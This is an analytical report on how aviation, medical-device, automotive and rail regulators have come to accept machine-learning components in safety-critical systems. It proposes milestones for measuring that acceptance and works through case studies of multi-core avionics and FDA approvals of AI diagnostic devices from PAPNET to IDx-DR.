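# How long safety regulators have taken to accept machine learning in critical systems, and what that implies for advanced AI

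## What regulators approve, and why a learned component does not fit

Safety regulators decide whether a medical device, an aircraft, a road vehicle or a train may go into use when its failure could injure people. They require assurance, which means evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that the system is safe enough for its purpose. An assurance regime is the set of rules, standards, assessors and procedures through which a regulator demands and judges this evidence. Today's regimes developed around machines that engineers designed function by function. They are poorly suited to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from explicit rules, and regulators in all four industries have had to work out what to accept in place of the usual evidence.

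A system for spotting other aircraft, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, shows the difficulty. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes it. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel colour images. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft visible in the image, evens out the colours and cuts the rest into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network takes each tile and returns a set of rectangles, each with a position, a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then links rectangles from successive frames into tracks, drops tracks that do not persist, and outputs a list of nearby aircraft with each one's position and time to collision.

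Only the middle step, perception, is learned. Daedalean runs everything else on conventional code because that makes the safety analysis easier. In the report's sample image, the system detects several real aircraft and also marks a few that are not there.

### What an inspector of ordinary software asks for

Inspectors of aircraft software usually work from DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote together. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning behind the previous edition, and that reasoning still holds. The team that wrote the tutorial came from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

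The developer starts with a finite list of required behaviours, each worded so that a test can confirm it. Every piece of code should trace to a requirement, and every requirement should have tests. The tests are based on the requirements, never on the code, because someone who writes a test from the code tends to assume the code is correct.

The inspector then looks at structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the requirements-based tests ran. These tests alone cannot reveal code that no requirement called for. But if they pass and have run all the code, the software is unlikely to contain an unintended function.

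The required coverage depends on a component's criticality level, which grades how bad its failure would be. Aviation's design assurance levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Railways use safety integrity levels, with 4 for the worst failures. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the structural coverage that DO-178C requires at aviation levels D to A: none at D, statement coverage at C, decision coverage at B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at A.

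A small example separates these measures. Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up or the flaps are in.

- Statement coverage needs only enough tests to run every line once.
- Decision coverage needs the warning to sound once and stay silent once. Two tests do it: gear up with flaps out, then gear down with flaps out. Both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the flaps.
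- MC/DC needs each condition to change the outcome on its own, which adds a third test: gear down with flaps in.

MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that means at least 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that real level A equipment contains expressions with that many inputs.

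### Why a network defeats each request

An engineer can write "detect any aircraft in the field of view" as a requirement for the camera system, but not the more detailed requirements beneath it. A single tile holds 786,432 numbers, and nobody can list which arrangements of them amount to a distant helicopter, which is the main reason to use a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training and has no "shall" statements behind it. The training data therefore serve as much of the specification, and someone reading the written requirements would not notice a gap in the data.

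Neural networks also lack traceability. An inspector can ask which requirement a line of ordinary code serves. The nearest equivalent in a network is a weight, one of the many numbers that training adjusts, and a single weight has no meaning that anyone could match to a requirement. Testing the weights one at a time would not help, because behaviour depends on the combined effect of all of them, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others.

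Coverage fails in a different way, because one test case is enough to reach 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The program that runs a network is essentially a loop that multiplies a neuron's inputs by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Any image, even a picture of empty sky, sends the computer through the whole loop. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input ran all of the code, so the computer calculated a value for every neuron, but fewer than 10% of the neurons activated, meaning that their output rose above a set threshold.

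In another of their results, a car-steering network correctly turned left for one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. Code coverage is meant to help expose unintended functions, but this one is in the network's weights. The network runs the same code for both images, so even 100% coverage does not reveal it.

The strictest grade of coverage, MC/DC, does not work for neural networks either. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full MC/DC of a network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function inside each neuron. A smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent has no branches to cover. The common alternative, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive one through unchanged, so each neuron is a two-way branch and each added neuron doubles the number of combinations.

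Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input drives above a threshold, and it helped them find thousands of errors. But it is weak evidence of safety, and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of the research literature, gives the main reason: a test set can score highly without showing that the network is resilient, because the score doesn't measure how strongly neurons respond or which of them respond together.

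Delseny and colleagues note that most of the ordinary checks still apply to the code that does the network's arithmetic, and they can catch an overflow or a rounding fault. These checks establish that the aircraft's computer runs the network faithfully, but not that the network does the right thing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* traces the difficulty to an assumption in conventional methods that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. *Technical Discipline*, the agency's description of its machine-learning specialism, states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The substitutes regulators have proposed mostly examine the data, the training and the finished model's measured performance.

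### How an approval limits what it covers

The developer of a frozen model fixes its weights before approval, so the same image always produces the same answer. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its weights in use. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, and distinguishes them by whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control. The agency worries that a learning system "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The evidence behind the approval would then describe an earlier version of the system. This is one reason American and European aviation regulators are starting with frozen models. However, freezing does not address the problems of requirements, traceability and coverage. A frozen network's response to an image unlike any in the tests is still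 unknown.

An approval also has an operating domain, the stated conditions under which it applies. For the aircraft detector, Cima and colleagues propose daylight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, weather clear enough for visual flight, at least 300 feet above the ground, and no more than 30 degrees of pitch or 60 degrees of roll. The domain limits what the developer has to show, which is good performance in clear daylight but not at night or in cloud. The developer must also make sure that the inputs in flight resemble the ones the evidence covers.

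The same report describes two uses for one network, which can send its list of nearby aircraft either to a pilot as advice or to a fully autonomous flight control system. If the network misses an aircraft in the first case, the pilot can still spot it by looking out of the window. The criticality level depends on how severe a failure would be, so it is set by how the network is used, not by the network itself. News that a regulator has "approved a neural network" therefore means little without the level.

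A safety case combines these elements into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. On European railways, an independent assessor must examine the system and its safety case before the authority considers an application. Delseny and colleagues list three ways to argue that a railway risk is acceptable: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in service, and explicit analysis of the risk. Codes of practice cover conventional risks, so the case for a novel learned component has to rely mainly on the other two.

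### Law, guidance, standards and individual approvals

In the United States, the binding rules are statutes passed by Congress and regulations that agencies such as the FAA issue under them. In Europe, the institutions of the European Union make the law. Aviation law sets general requirements. The FAA summarises its own regulations as requiring that a system perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard, and neither requirement excludes a neural network.

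Regulators issue guidance, which is not mandatory. Much of it names a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a legal requirement. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant who chooses this means must follow it in full. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) does the same for Europe, and lets an applicant use another method if it ensures equivalent safety and EASA approves it.

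Committees of engineers write industry standards, often with regulators taking part. RTCA, EUROCAE and SAE International publish them for aviation, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for road vehicles, and the European committee CENELEC for railways. A standard gains official weight when a law or guidance refers to it.

A regulator grants an individual approval to one applicant for one product. If the guidance does not fit, the regulator and the applicant can agree on a means of compliance for that project alone. The FAA records such agreements in issue papers, while EASA uses special conditions and certification review items.

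Some documents do not fit neatly into these categories. Despite its title, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a concept paper that states it is not definitive guidance, yet EASA can invoke it within a single certification project. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is an information report on whether existing standards suit machine learning, and offers no method an applicant could follow. EASA has also published detailed specifications on trustworthy AI for comment, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Anyone who uses documents to date the arrival of an assurance regime has to check which kind each one is. For learned components in aircraft, the general law and the approval procedure were already in place, but there was no agreed means of compliance.

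### Four approval systems

The industries differ most in who has to be convinced, and whether that happens before the product reaches the public.

| Industry | Form of approval | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Review before sale, for a stated medical use; many low-risk devices are exempt | Food and Drug Administration in the United States; independent "notified bodies" in the EU |
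| Aircraft | Type certification of a design, which then covers every aircraft built to it | FAA, EASA and their counterparts elsewhere |
| Road vehicles, Europe and Japan | Type approval of a vehicle model before sale | A government approval authority |
| Road vehicles, United States | Self-certification against federal standards | The manufacturer; the federal regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards |
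| Rail, Europe | Authorisation before entry into service | An independent assessor, then the authority |

A learned component usually reaches the regulator as part of a larger system. Delseny and colleagues explain that car equipment has no certification of its own; the vehicle model must conform to national and international rules, while manufacturers voluntarily adopt ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures. In the United States, a new driving function can reach the road before any outside body has examined the evidence for it.

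A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can serve as a starting forecast. For example, a person estimating how long a new railway line will take can look up how long earlier lines took before studying the plans. Anyone forecasting how long assurance for advanced AI will take has no completed case to extrapolate from, and official schedules tend to be aspirational. But four industries have already had to decide whether to trust learned components, and their experience provides some durations to start from.

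## Decide what counts as acceptance and when the clock starts

A duration needs a start event and an end event, and people who study delays often choose different ones. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on the time between health research and its use, but could compare few of them because the papers measured different things at different points. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three earlier studies all arrived at 17 years, but each had measured a different, if overlapping, part of the process, so the matching figures do not confirm one another. Estimates of how long regulators took to accept learned components can go wrong in the same way unless the start and end events are defined first.

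### Six milestones

Acceptance comes in stages. Six dated events, or milestones, mark them, with a separate date for each industry and regulator.

1. The regulator publishes its first document devoted to learned components. A roadmap or discussion paper counts, but a passing mention in a broader document does not.
2. The regulator first approves a learned component in an advisory role, where a person checks the output. That person must have both the duty and the time to reject a wrong output before it does harm.
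3. The regulator first approves a learned component whose output no person checks.
4. A standards body publishes the first agreed industry standard that an applicant could follow, which rules out SAE International's 2021 information report.
5. The regulator issues its first final rule or guidance. Drafts and concept papers do not count.
6. Approval becomes routine, meaning that one regulator approves at least ten products with learned components, from at least three applicants, within 24 months.

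Daedalean's aircraft detector would count towards milestone 2 if it advised a pilot and towards milestone 3 if it sent its output to an autonomous flight control system.

The numbers in milestone 6 are a judgement. Requiring three applicants stops one company's product line from meeting the threshold alone. Ten approvals is few enough to be reachable for aircraft and trains, which have few new designs, but too many for a regulator to treat each one as an exception. The exact figure hardly matters for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved far more than ten that use AI by 5 December 2025, as covered in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Routine approval measures how often a regulator is satisfied, but the evidence behind each approval may still be thin, as that title suggests.

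The milestones need not occur in numerical order. A regulator can approve products one at a time for years before it writes any guidance.

### Three possible starting points

The longest clock starts when someone demonstrates the technology. This suits a forecaster who can see that something works and wants to know when regulators will accept it. But a laboratory result, a prototype and a product on sale in another industry could each count as the demonstration, and they may be decades apart. The wait also includes years when no company wanted approval, and the regulator isn't responsible for those.

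Starting the clock at the first application counts only the time when the regulator had a real product to judge, but applications are usually confidential. According to Avionics International's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020), EASA would not confirm when it wrote its general requirements for one new kind of processor, because the date could reveal which project had prompted them. Applications that companies later withdrew are even harder to find, so successes are overrepresented among the known ones.

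The clock could start with the regulator's first document. Anyone can check its date, and the regulator has clearly recognised the problem by then. But the regulator chooses when to publish, so an agency that ignored a technology for ten years and then produced a discussion paper and a rule within two years would look fast. If approvals came before the document, the measured duration would be negative.

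The main clock starts with the regulator's first public document, whose date is the easiest of the three to find and check across all four industries. A second, longer measure starts at the demonstration date. Application dates are useful only where the regulator or the applicant has published them. Negative durations stay in the record because they show that the regulator approved a system before publishing guidance.

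### Coding rules

- Count frozen models only, unless the entry notes otherwise.
- Record the criticality level of every approval. If no source gives it, enter "unknown".
- Keep planned dates separate from actual ones.
- If an event has not happened, code the case as censored on 6 December 2026. In a censored case only a minimum duration is known. For example, if a regulator published its first document in January 2020 and still has no final guidance, the duration is at least 6 years and 11 months. Dropping such cases would leave only the faster ones.
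- If an event has happened but nobody has published its date, enter the latest date by which it must have happened. This is not a censored case, because the wait is over.
- Do not count the approval of a whole system as acceptance of its learned part unless the regulator examined that part.

The last rule calls for the regulator's own records, since marketing is a poor guide to what an approval covers. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with the public summaries of their FDA applications. It classed 12.6% of the devices as discrepant, meaning that companies advertised AI capabilities the clearance did not support, and another 6.7% as contentious.

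An approval can also cover a learned component without mentioning it. Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020) stressed in *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* that regulators should state clearly whether a device is based on AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* linked each device on the FDA's AI list to the agency's decision summary and took the date, risk class and approval route from that summary. Other industries have no equally convenient list.

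### A worked example: multi-core processors

Aviation regulators have recently dealt with another new technology that existing guidance did not cover, the multi-core processor, which does not involve machine learning. A multi-core processor has two or more cores that can run software at the same time. The cores share memory and other resources, so when two programs need the same resource at once, one has to wait.

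This delay, known as interference, rarely matters in a phone. But *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Jean and colleagues, 2017) explains that functions on a flight control computer run in cycles of around 10 milliseconds, and that missing a single deadline can in some cases be catastrophic. It adds that avionics makers have to treat interference as a fault, though chip makers regard it as a performance bottleneck.

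DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, covers only software on a single core because it was finished before civil aircraft used multi-core processors, according to the Certification Authorities Software Team's *Multi-core Processors* (2016). This gap was narrower than the one for neural networks, because the software still had written requirements and traceable code. Engineers lacked proof that it would finish on time, but they could measure the delays. *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics* (Radack, Tiedeman and Parkinson, 2018) describes how the equipment maker Collins Aerospace generated more interference than normal operation would cause and recorded how much each program slowed down. The results gave a worst-case running time, which engineers could allow for in the schedule.

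The main events span more than two decades. IBM introduced the first multi-core processor in 2001, according to *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026). Mutuel and colleagues date the regulators' first requirements for dual-core processors to 2012, when they appeared in a paper for use within individual projects. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators' representatives, published a position paper, CAST-32, in 2014 and a revised version, CAST-32A, in November 2016. The FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* describes the group's papers as neither policy nor guidance, but applicants followed them.

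In March 2021 Transport Canada authorised the PU-3000, a flight computer from the Montreal company CMC Electronics, at level A, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. EASA then issued formal guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed with *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). In September 2024 Collins Aerospace (2024) announced the first FAA equipment approval for a multi-core processor with all its cores in use.

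The table gives the time from each possible start to each possible end, in rounded years. Figures in the first three rows could be off by up to a year, because only the year of the starting event is known.

| Start | CMC approval, March 2021 | EASA guidance, January 2022 | FAA guidance, January 2024 | Collins approval, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multi-core chip, 2001 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 23 |
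| First project paper, 2012 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| First public paper, 2014 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Revised public paper, November 2016 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A critic of slow regulators could truthfully report 23 years and a defender four. The easiest way to bias a duration, often without noticing, is to choose the start after seeing the end, so analysts must choose it before they look at the dates. Counted from the first public paper, acceptance took seven to ten years, depending on the milestone.

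There is no application date from which to start the clock. Radack and colleagues write that Collins had been discussing multi-core safety with US Army and Air Force airworthiness agencies since 2013, and that an FAA project was under way by 2018. Collins's approval therefore took at least six years from application, and possibly several more.

The guidance also shows why planned dates need their own column. In February 2020 EASA told Avionics International that it aimed to publish joint guidance with the FAA later that year. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2022/001/R* (2022) dates the draft for comment to 2 October 2020 and the final text to 26 January 2022. The agency received 229 comments, none of which disagreed with the proposal. The FAA's version appeared two years after EASA's. Using the planned date would have given six years from the first public paper, but the actual figures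 were eight for EASA and ten for the FAA.

EASA wrote its guidance after good experience with the same material in certification projects. Approvals came before the formal document, which mostly recorded existing practice.

### Which approval was the first?

CMC Electronics called the PU-3000 the world's first multicore avionics computer, and Collins called its own approval the "first-ever" of its kind from the FAA. Both claims can be true because they describe different things. Transport Canada authorised CMC's computer, and the FAA and EASA reciprocally accepted that authorisation. CMC ran only the operating system and some background services across several cores, which let it control the interference between them. The FAA itself approved Collins's display, which can use every core at once for software at all criticality levels.

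Neither was the first approval of equipment containing a multi-core processor. In February 2020, the FAA and EASA both told Avionics International that they had already approved such equipment, but would not identify it or give a number. EASA added that most companies switched on only some of the cores.

Whether an early approval of a multi-core chip counts as acceptance depends on how many cores were active. CAST-32A applies only if at least two cores are active and the software or hardware is at level A, B or C. A company that uses one core follows the ordinary guidance and shows that the inactive cores cannot interfere. The regulator has then approved equipment with a multi-core chip without assessing the new feature, several cores running at once. Similarly, an authority can approve a car without examining the neural network that processes its camera images. Because the early multi-core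 approvals are confidential, the date of the first one that would count is unknown.

Company publicity also makes the Collins approval hard to date. AIN (2024) identifies the display as the MFD-4068. Avionics International had reported that the FAA was already conducting its final certification review of this display in February 2020, four and a half years before the announcement. An undated product page, Collins Aerospace's *MFD-4068 multi function display*, still describes full civil certification as in progress. The September 2024 date comes from Collins's press release, so it needs checking against the FAA's records before anyone relies on it. Company publicity also tends to drop qualifiers. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, in one passage called the approval the FAA's first for "a multi-core avionics system", omitting the words "fully enabled".

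A first approval also leaves questions open. The FAA's 2024 guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. It also excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once, because the agency judged that neither industry nor regulators knew enough about it. In June 2025, nine months after Collins's announcement, the U.S. Army's *Industry collaboration forges new airworthiness guide* (2025) described a playbook for multi-core certification that was still awaiting release. Sharp and colleagues report that the UK defence sector still treats safety-critical multi-core processors as novel. The FAA and EASA have not published the number of approvals, so nobody outside the agencies can tell whether approval has become routine under milestone 6.

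Multi-core processors are a comparison and do not belong in the reference class. Their path to acceptance was easier in two ways than that of a learned component at the same criticality level. Regulators could specify what evidence would be adequate, in ten objectives for levels A and B. Manufacturers also had a pressing reason to persist, because many single-core chips were likely to become obsolete. Both points suggest that learned components will take longer, but one case is not enough to set a minimum time.

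## Medical devices: approvals came decades before guidance

The FDA approved its first medical devices with learned components in autumn 1995. It published its first paper on how to regulate them in 2019 and its first final guidance in December 2024, so dating acceptance from the final guidance would put it 29 years too late.

### Cervical smears and mammograms

For a Pap smear, a doctor takes cells from the cervix and a laboratory technician searches them under a microscope for signs of cancer. American laboratories examined about 50 million smears a year in the mid-1990s and missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*. A 1988 law required laboratories to re-examine a random 10% of the smears they had called normal. In Vivo's *Smear Campaign* (1996) describes two machines whose makers promised a better way to re-examine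 smears.

Neuromedical Systems, a company in New York State, made PAPNET. Koss, Sherman and colleagues describe it in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* as an interactive instrument based on a neural network. A laboratory sent slides to the company, whose machine scanned each one and used the network to pick out the 128 cells most likely to be abnormal. A technician at the laboratory then examined pictures of those cells on a screen and made the diagnosis.

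The second machine, NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC, worked on whole slides. It rescreened every smear that technicians had called normal and selected the most suspicious for another manual check, instead of the random 10%.

The FDA approved AutoPap on 29 September 1995 after a seven-month review, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH TARGETING AUTOPAP 300 QC CERVICAL CYTOLOGY READER TO 5-6 LARGEST LABS*. The earliest decision on the FDA's list of AI devices has the same date. This was about six weeks before the approval of PAPNET, which is commonly but incorrectly described as the first AI device. According to the FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), the company applied on 21 September 1994, an advisory panel recommended approval on 7 August 1995, and the agency approved the device on 8 November, less than 14 months after the application.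 Both machines meet milestone 2, the first approval in an advisory role.

Neuromedical's application included a trial with 10 laboratories, 10,003 patients and 12,052 samples. The Spokesman-Review also gives the FDA's figures for a test on 1,247 smears, in which PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones.

The FDA had told applicants what it wanted in *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), two months before PAPNET's application arrived. It asked for a comparison with manual microscopy in which neither reader knew the other's result. Companies had to test the production model, not a prototype, at three to five sites and fix the hypothesis and sample size beforehand. They also had to report sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly passes). Studies on archived slides would count only as feasibility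 studies.

These requirements apply equally to a neural network, a hand-written program or a new stain. The document comes closest to discussing learned components in a single sentence, which says that "black box-type" devices with little room for human intervention may need software validation studies.

The FDA needed no special policy mainly because it could judge from a device's outputs whether the device was safe and effective for a stated use. A biopsy or a panel of experts can establish the correct reading of a smear, which makes medical error rates easier to measure than crash rates. Nobody had to trace a model's weights to requirements, as an aircraft software inspector would have wanted.

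The arrangement still caused problems for applicants. In Vivo reports that NeoPath set out to automate the whole screening process but settled for quality control because FDA policy kept changing.

NeoPath applied in June 1996 to use AutoPap for the first reading of a smear, and an FDA panel turned it down that September. The company then submitted prospective data from about 31,500 slides, and the FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the approval record, the machine could mark up to 25% of slides as "requiring no further review". The approval excluded slides from high-risk patients and any slide that wasn't a conventionally prepared smear.

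No person checked AutoPap's output for those slides, so the approval meets milestone 3 if AutoPap's decision rules were learned. The FDA's list supports the view that they were. So does a patent for a Pap-smear analyser of the period, *Apparatus for automated identification of thick cell groupings on a biological specimen*, which describes decision rules computed from thousands of objects in "training Pap smears". On this evidence, the FDA in 1998 accepted a learned component whose output no person checked for some slides, in the class of devices it considers riskiest.

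Approval did not guarantee customers. Laboratories told In Vivo that the machines added to the cost of a cheap test, because technicians still had to read nearly everything. The FDA recorded the withdrawal of PAPNET's approval on 4 June 2009.

Mammography followed the same pattern. In June 1998 the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, which scanned film mammograms and marked spots that looked like tumours or suspicious calcium deposits. Radiologists had to read the films unaided before looking at the marks. Warren Burhenne and colleagues published the main supporting study in 2000. The device marked 906 of 1,083 known cancers. It also marked 89 of 115 earlier mammograms on which a panel of radiologists, looking back, thought the cancer had been visible enough to act on. These tests used archived films, so they measured what the software could find but not how radiologists would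 behave once they had it.

### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything. IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx, let a family doctor's office screen for the damage. Staff photographed both eyes, and the software returned either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to retest in 12 months. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018, about three months after IDx applied.

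Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial the same year. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 primary care sites in the United States. The camera operators were clinic staff with no experience of retinal imaging, and the company gave them a few hours' training. IDx froze the software before the trial. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference diagnosis from more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes, without seeing the software's results.

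In the 819 participants with complete results, the software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly passed 556 of the 621 who did not. The FDA announced these results as a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, while the published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%. Both sets of figures beat the goals fixed in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the paper's confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. The software missed about one in eight of the patients who should have seen a specialist. The FDA had to weigh those missed cases against the many people with diabetes who never get an eye examination.

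The FDA called IDx-DR the first device to provide a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. That claim depends on its exact wording, because AutoPap had done something similar twenty years earlier. AutoPap worked in a specialist laboratory and could dismiss only the slides it rated least suspicious, while people read the rest. IDx-DR gave every result, positive or negative, in a clinic where nobody was qualified to overrule it. For forecasting purposes, the first unchecked output dates from 1998 and the first complete unchecked diagnosis from 2018.

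### How one approval leads to hundreds

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, for which the company must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. PAPNET, AutoPap and ImageChecker all went through premarket approval.

Most devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and the company must show that any differences in technology raise no new kinds of safety question.

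The De Novo route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA reviews the device, creates a category for it and writes "special controls", the requirements that every later device in the category must meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. IDx-DR went through De Novo in 2018, and in August 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate.

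This speeds acceptance because the regulator settles the hardest question, what evidence would be enough, only once per category. The second applicant can read a summary of the first applicant's tests, and the reviewer can compare the new results with the earlier ones. In *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025), a regulatory adviser recommends that developers look for predicates in the FDA's AI list.

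The agency can also move a whole category down a class once it has enough experience. It did this in January 2020 for mammography aids, whose makers had needed full premarket approval for more than 21 years. The same final order also covered software for finding lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts every authorisation on the FDA's list to the end of 2025.

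| Period | Authorisations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 |

Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 gained authorization through 510(k), 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. Lenz found only ten in the first ten years. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

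The totals are approximate. A new version of an old product counts again if it needed its own submission. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses devices described in other words. It also sometimes adds older devices to the list later. The list is heavily skewed towards radiology, which made up more than three quarters of the authorisations in 2023–2025.

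According to Mesko's yearly counts, the FDA authorised four devices in 2013 and six in 2014, which just meets milestone 6 (routine approval), which requires ten in 24 months. It authorised 18 in 2016 alone. Approval therefore became routine roughly between 2014 and 2016, provided that those authorisations went to at least three companies. At that time the agency had not yet published anything devoted to machine learning.

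The growth came partly from neural networks, which became much better at reading images after 2012, and partly from far more companies having products to submit. The 510(k) route let the FDA handle the increase, but it doesn't explain the growth by itself, because it had existed throughout the slow years.

### How good the evidence is

A device that resembles its predicate closely enough may need little clinical testing, and critics argue that the FDA has let too many devices through on this basis. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*. Fewer than one in five summaries mentioned a prospective study, which collects new cases as they arrive instead of using archived ones. About 16% gave no detail of the AI. The review also cites a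 finding that as many as a third of the predicates contained no AI, in which case the older device's record is no evidence about the learned part of the new one.

The study of benefit-risk reporting whose method the previous section used found similar results. Of 691 devices, nearly half had summaries that omitted the study design, and over 95% had summaries that omitted the demographic make-up of the data.

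The FDA replies on the list's own page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that every listed device has met the premarket requirements, including a review of whether its studies suited its intended use. The page also says that the public summaries "do not include most of the information" that an application may contain, so a study's absence from the summary is weak evidence that it was absent from the application. Archived images can also be a fair test of a frozen model, since its accuracy on them should carry over if they resemble the images it will process in use.

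This answers the charge that the FDA approves devices without seeing the evidence, but it doesn't let outsiders confirm that the files are any better than the summaries. Accuracy on archived images is also only part of what matters. In mammography, for example, Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that American radiologists had read with computer-aided detection against about 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. The software had marked most cancers in the laboratory, but 17 years after the first approval it had not made radiologists any better at finding them.

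The standard of evidence behind the FDA's approvals varies. An archive study would have counted as preliminary under the 1994 document, but many later clearances appear to rest on little else. Approvals accelerated after 2015 partly because the FDA required less evidence for each device.

The FDA has refused to go further and exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. A petitioner requested the exemption, under certain conditions, in October 2025. The agency declined in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Many products were at stake, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption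 arguments*. A Federal Register notice of 16 September 2026 concerns exemptions for the same kinds of software, so the refusal may not be final.

### The guidance arrives

The FDA's documents on learned components all date from the past eight years.

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Proposed framework for modifications to AI-based software | Discussion paper |
| January 2021 | Action plan for AI-based software | Plan |
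| April 2023 | Predetermined change control plans | Draft guidance |
| December 2024 | Predetermined change control plans | Final guidance |
| January 2025 | Life-cycle management of AI-enabled devices | Draft guidance |
| August 2025 | Predetermined change control plans, reissued | Final guidance |
| August 2026 | Generative AI-enabled devices | Discussion paper |

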